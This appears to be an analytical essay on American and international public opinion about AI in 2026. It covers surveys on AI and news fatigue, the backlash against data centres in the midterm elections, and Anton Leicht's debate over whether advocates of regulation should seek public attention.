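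The evidence is clearest on marketing. Tom's Guide's *Companies are adding AI to their marketing* reports a WordPress VIP survey in which 60% of Americans said AI in companies' messages put them off. WordPress VIP sells publishing software to businesses, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Hungarian Conservative cites Washington State University research which found that people were less inclined to buy a product or service when its description mentioned AI. People who dislike AI as a selling point may not dislike news about it.

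Pressure at work is harder to isolate because Talker's 29% combines people who feel that social media pushes AI on them with people who feel that their work does. Talker's story also draws on a second meaning of "AI fatigue", common in business writing, which is the exhaustion of people who work with AI. People can have this kind of fatigue without reading about AI. Siddhant Khare, a software engineer quoted in the story, found that AI wrote his code faster but left him reviewing its output and learning one new tool after another.

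None of these surveys measures whether people are tired of AI-generated content. The closest result comes from the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), based on a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories. In that survey, 62% were concerned about false or misleading news online, up four percentage points from a year earlier. The report lists deepfakes and "AI slop" among the reasons for rising concern in Western Europe. But the question measures worry about being deceived, which might make people pay more attention to AI.

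| Survey result | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| 54% of Americans getting tired of hearing about AI | Any of the four, in unknown proportions |
| 29% of Americans see AI mostly pushed on them by social media or work | Product promotion and workplace pressure, combined |
| 60% of Americans put off by AI in brand messages | Marketing |
| 62% across 48 markets concerned about false news online | Partly AI-generated content, but worry rather than tiredness |
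| 60% of young Hungarians lean towards "talked about too much" | Talk about AI, which may include product news |
| 37% of young Americans and 21% of young Hungarians want more public discussion | Demand for discussion, not tiredness |

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review argued in October that people resent companies' relentless efforts to put AI into every part of life more than they resent the technology. That could explain why people who are tired of AI still use it heavily. Half of American adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023, even though more adults expect AI to affect them badly than well. The explanation fits Talker's results, since at least 23% of its respondents must both use AI and be tired of hearing about it. But it is the magazine's interpretation. The polls it cites measure use, nervousness and disapproval, which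 don't show whether people are tired of hearing about AI, since someone who disapproves of it may be eager to read about it.

### Tired of AI or of the news as a whole

Americans say much the same about news in general. In December 2025, 52% were worn out by it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News* (2026). Pew's survey is sounder than Talker's because its 3,560 respondents came from a standing panel that represents all US adults. Talker's figure for AI is only two points higher, so 54% is unremarkable for a subject that is constantly in the news. The similar figures don't prove that people tired of AI are simply tired of news. If the same people had answered both questions, anywhere from 6% to 52% of them could have been tired of both.

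Pew Research Center's *Americans’ news fatigue isn’t going away* found that about two-thirds of Americans already felt worn out by the news in 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT. Price (2020), in *Republicans are more likely than Democrats to suffer from news fatigue*, puts the figure at 66%, from a survey of more than 12,000 adults. The share has since fallen to 52%, although the questions may not have been identical. General news fatigue in the United States therefore seems to have eased during the years when AI coverage grew most.

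The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people across the markets it surveyed sometimes or often tried to avoid the news in 2026, about the same as in 2025 but well above the 29% in 2017. The share who were very or extremely interested in news fell from 59% in 2021 to just under 46%. That fall alone could reduce the number of interested readers for AI stories by about 22%.

Interest seems to have fallen mostly among people who were never devoted readers. Casual users, who typically follow the news once a week and have little interest in it, grew from 16% to 25% of respondents. The most engaged group shrank from 29% to 22%, but those who remained in it used news about as much as before. A writer on AI could therefore keep loyal readers but reach fewer of the people who used to come across the subject by chance.

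Heavy coverage of particular stories may drive people away from news altogether. News avoidance rose by nine points in Norway and seven in Denmark in one year. The Reuters Institute suggests that the crisis over Greenland contributed in both countries, and that in Norway extensive reporting on two scandals involving the crown princess may have been too much for some people. None of these stories was about AI, but people who stopped following the news because of them would have missed AI stories too.

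We can't tell whether AI now has a similar effect. The Reuters Institute asked how well the media had covered six long-running stories, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine, but not AI. A direct test would ask the same people whether they were tired of hearing about each of ten subjects, including AI. If 54% were tired of AI, that would show a lot of fatigue with AI in particular if the average for all the subjects were 25%, but little if it were 50%.

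### Whether tired people stop paying attention

People can say they are tired of a subject and still follow it. In a 2018 Pew survey of Americans, 62% of those who followed the news most of the time said they were worn out by it, according to The Washington Times (2018). Among those who followed it less often, the figure was 78%. Some people in this second group may have cut back because they were tired, but a single survey can't show that.

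The same caution applies to AI. In March 2025, only 8% of adults in Pew's browsing study opened a news article that discussed AI in depth. Even if all of them were among Talker's 54%, the other 46 percentage points would be people who opened no such article that month. The browsing data undercounted reading, and the two surveys were a year apart, but many of those who say they are tired of AI were probably already reading little about it. They may be tired of headlines, advertisements and other people's conversation.

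To see whether growing fatigue changes behaviour, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Gurr and Metag (2021), in *Examining Avoidance of Ongoing Political Issues in the News*, studied fatigue with Brexit this way. They surveyed Swiss adults three times between April and June 2019, starting with 1,338 people, and analysed the answers of 796. They compared each person's answers only with that person's answers at other times, so stable differences between people, such as a lifelong dislike of politics, couldn't produce the result.

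When a person's fatigue with Brexit rose by one point on a five-point scale, their tendency to skip articles about it rose by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). This is a modest increase, typically from about 2.4 to 2.7. Their tendency to stop reading or drift off during an article rose by 0.21 points. Fatigue and the other opinions in the model, such as interest in Brexit, together explained 4.6% of the changes in how much people skipped articles and 1.7% of the changes in how much they stopped reading or drifted off.

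Part of the link also comes from the way Gurr and Metag measured fatigue. Three of their nine questions asked whether people paid attention to the issue or wanted information about it, for example whether they followed it "with attention", and Gurr and Metag counted a lack of either as fatigue. People who score high on such a scale will almost inevitably report skipping more articles. Talker's question about being tired of hearing about AI doesn't measure attention or the wish for information, so it may predict behaviour less well. However, people who left the panel after the first survey had been more tired of Brexit and less interested in it than those who stayed, which Gurr and Metag think may have led them to underestimate the effect.

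Average fatigue with Brexit barely moved over the seven weeks, from 2.71 to 2.70 and back to 2.71, while average interest fell from 3.17 to 2.98. The most tired people dropped out of the survey, which may have hidden a rise in fatigue. But people can also lose interest without becoming irritated, and a survey that measures only whether they are tired of AI would miss that.

Fatigue had no significant effect on whether people avoided talking about Brexit. Gurr and Metag suggest that conversation may let tired people catch up on news they missed or complain about the subject. If AI follows the same pattern, clicks on AI articles could fall while people keep discussing AI at work and at home, which would not show up in publishers' figures.

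## Which aspects of AI have become political issues

People who are tired of hearing about AI may still turn out to vote against a data centre. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) counted 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, on 3 November 2026. Voters sided with the industry on only one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two industry wins. Either way, data centres have become a political issue in a way that loss of control over AI, which could do far more harm, has not.

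### Data centres, the environment and jobs

In March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

Few opponents of data centres gave AI itself as a reason. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in a separate survey in April, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned local quality of life. Only 14% expressed generally negative views of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some others named specific worries about the technology. Since 71% of Americans oppose a local data centre, the 14% figure suggests that roughly one American in ten opposes one partly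 out of a general dislike of AI.

Opinion turned against data centres quickly. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares two Pew Research Center surveys, the second of 10,548 adults.

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Energy costs at home | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
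| Quality of life for neighbours | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Even the two supposed benefits, jobs and tax revenue, lost support. But many people in Pew's survey were unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, and few respondents in a June poll said they knew a lot about them, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). People can evidently form firm opinions about local data centres without paying them much attention.

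Concern about AI's wider environmental impact also grew in the year to September, according to a poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Saad reported that the share of workers who fear technology could make their jobs obsolete rose too, by about a third to 27%.

### What is near and what is grave

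These figures suggest that people pay attention to nearby problems before the gravest ones, even though concern about the gravest is just as widespread. In September, 73% of American adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI threatening human survival, about the same share as opposed a local data centre. Feelings about data centres were somewhat stronger, with 48% strongly opposed and 38% very concerned about survival. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a ten-point gap can't explain why data centres were on 41 ballots and AI's threat to human survival was on none.

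Data centres are partly an obtrusive issue, because people who live near one hear its cooling systems and may blame it for their electricity bills. But direct experience can't be the whole explanation, because many people in Pennsylvania were reacting to data centres that had only been proposed. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that the state had only 16 data centres in operation and 273 planned, yet it was one of four states that together attracted over half of all spending on data centre advertisements.

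Residents can act on a data centre proposal because it has an address, a developer and a date on which the council will decide. Voters in Granville, Ohio, banned data centres outright. They have no comparable way to stop an AI system from helping someone build a weapon or from escaping its developers' control. Job loss is an intermediate case, because it affects people as directly as any harm from AI, but no town can vote to stop an employer from buying software. The focus groups in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* fit this explanation, since people in them worried about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain.

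### AI in the midterm campaigns

Between January and August 2026, campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres in races for governor, the House and the Senate. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), which used data from the tracking firm AdImpact, found that the money was split almost equally between the parties. Both parties mostly argued that data centres get too many tax breaks, raise electricity bills and should be restrained.

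Spending then grew. Otterbein and Thompson, also using AdImpact's data, report $173 million for the general election, of which Democrats spent $140 million and Republicans $28 million. This total isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because it includes at least one race for a state legislature. AdImpact could not identify any advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres.

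Few of these campaigns were about AI's most serious dangers. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats and their allies used messages about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor, after only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common theme linked the companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, and others talked about protecting children or about AI's role in denying people health care. The group's list of themes doesn't include job losses, though messages about jobs had done best in the October 2025 test.

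Tech Oversight campaigns against technology companies and was urging Democrats to keep up the attack, so it had reason to make the trend look large. It argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, which would make the advertisements good evidence of what moves voters. But according to Reason, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centres were doing badly. Campaigns also copy one another. Greenwood (2026), in *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*, reported that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres by late September. It's unlikely that all of them had done careful research.

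### Whether the issue changed votes

AI data centres, like most issues, appear more important when voters rate issues individually than when they name the most important one. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% of voters named data centres as the most important issue facing the country. In the exit polls, a majority called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters were most concerned with economic issues.

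*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centres helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. An exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But an advantage on an issue doesn't necessarily change votes. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their community, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

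Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats whose advertising featured data centres tended to do worse than other Democrats. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to contrast themselves with. The choice of races may also matter, since NPR found that the advertisements clustered in states with close contests, while Democrats in safe seats can win easily without mentioning data centres.

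Candidates backed by the AI industry did poorly in the midterms, though it's hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit, spent $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries on the elections. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of this money to crypto, leaving about $80 million for AI. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), but Republicans lost in many places that year for reasons unrelated to AI.

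### Parties without a settled position

A party can keep an issue alive for years by repeating a position until its supporters adopt it, as happened with climate change. Neither American party had such a position on AI in 2026. In July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports an early October poll in which Democrats had a small lead in trust on AI, but many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

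Politicians disagreed within their parties and changed their minds, so voters had little chance to learn a party line. President Trump and many other Republicans argued that data centres bring jobs and that the United States must stay ahead of China, but Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called for restrictions. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, declared the state "all in on AI" in 2025 but was asking for new safeguards by the following summer.

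The five-to-one Democratic lead in general election spending may be the start of a partisan divide. In March, Gallup found that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed a local data centre. If the parties do divide, Republicans who worry about data centres may come to see them as a Democratic issue.

### The argument against seeking attention

Anton Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that more public attention often won't help people who want AI regulated, though many of them assume it would. He uses "salience" to mean an issue's prominence in politics generally, not only its rank in polls.

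He starts from the claim that AI's effects are diffuse. Benefits such as economic growth and faster drug discovery reach people so indirectly that few will credit AI for them. The dangers he considers most pressing, including biological and cyber misuse and AI agents that behave unpredictably, may give little clear warning until something goes wrong. Local layoffs are much easier to see. He therefore expects voters to realise that AI is important without an accurate idea of why.

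Politicians who notice that AI matters to voters then try to connect it with grievances people already have. Leicht's example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of corporate power who now calls for a pause in AI development. How strongly the public turns against AI will depend less on its actual risks than on whether such connections convince people and how angry they already are about prices or big companies.

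Leicht concludes that policy made when public attention is high is volatile and imprecise. During a recession, Congress might pass harsh AI laws even if the technology had barely changed that year, then lose interest once the economy recovered. He thinks imprecision is especially harmful in rules for the most advanced systems, where a roughly correct law might be worse than no law. Heavy-handed rules could lead companies to use their best models internally instead of releasing them, which would give the public less influence over what happens next.

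He doesn't want to keep every AI issue quiet. Large-scale redistribution in response to job losses, for example, could never pass without public support, so he advises advocates to prepare workable proposals before the public demands it. He also accepts that public attention is effective for blocking proposals. A coalition ranging from Nashville musicians to people who fear human extinction from AI defeated proposals to stop American states from regulating AI. Its members agree much less on what the law should require than they did on opposing those proposals.

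### The case for public pressure

Advocates of publicity reply that the companies don't want regulation and will spend heavily to prevent it. They argue that officials hear constantly from lobbyists, and that only voters can threaten officials with worse consequences than the industry can. Leicht calls this reaction rational, and warns the companies that if they refuse every compromise, they will push moderate critics into alliances with populists who would regulate them far more harshly. He also thinks supporters of regulation already have enough money and influence in Washington to negotiate without a mass movement.

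Some advocates also argue that experts should accept almost every interview, even if reporters get details wrong, because moments like the burst of warnings in spring 2023 are rare and short. They expect most viewers to remember only that serious people are worried. Others who share the worry object that viewers may remember only that AI is powerful, which could encourage companies and governments to race to develop it.

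Publicity can also build organisations that last after the publicity fades, as Downs expected of issues in general. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement when reactors at Fukushima in Japan failed in 2011, and mass protests followed within days. An AI accident might have little political effect in a country where nobody was ready to organise a response.

Leicht raises the objection that his view is undemocratic because it would delay the public's say on a technology that will affect everyone. He answers that elected representatives may reasonably work on a problem during their terms and let voters judge the results, and he asks for quiet at least until the run-up to the next presidential election. This answer works only if voters can see the results and undo them, but voters can't judge a compromise they have never heard of, and some decisions about AI may be hard to reverse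 two years later.

### What each side needs to be true

Leicht's strategy works only if companies make real concessions without public pressure. If they don't, keeping the issue quiet just protects them. The evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that they will. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI super PACs changed tactics only in the face of a bipartisan backlash. Shapiro and Abbott likewise called for limits as public opposition grew. The strategy also requires that a few organisations can keep an issue quiet, which nobody managed with data centres.

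The campaigns' grievances, however, fit his account closely. Advertisements tied AI to prices and corruption far more often than to what AI systems might do. In Texas, winning Democrats ran against tax breaks for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an activist there who said rural voters saw the same people closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". That complaint is about public spending and would apply equally to subsidies unrelated to AI.

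The advocates need pressure to produce laws that address the dangers they care about. A ban on data centres in Granville may protect its residents from noise, but the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model. Advocates who fear loss of control therefore need the backlash to spread attention from one aspect of AI to the others.

There are some signs that opposition to data centres leads to wider concern about AI. After the election, voters polled by Cygnal wanted a crackdown on AI companies as well as data centres. Lichtenberg thought the backlash had prepared people to believe Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic. A few candidates who began with electricity bills also went on to talk about AI's other dangers.

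But dislike of data centres doesn't seem to have turned people against AI as a whole. Navigator Research found that between September and early October, when campaigns were spending heavily on attacks on data centres, the share of Americans with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the unfavourable share fell from 51% to 45%. If hostility to data centres were spreading quickly to AI itself, those figures should have moved the other way. The change between the two polls may be partly chance, though, and a general opinion of AI is different from attention to its dangers.
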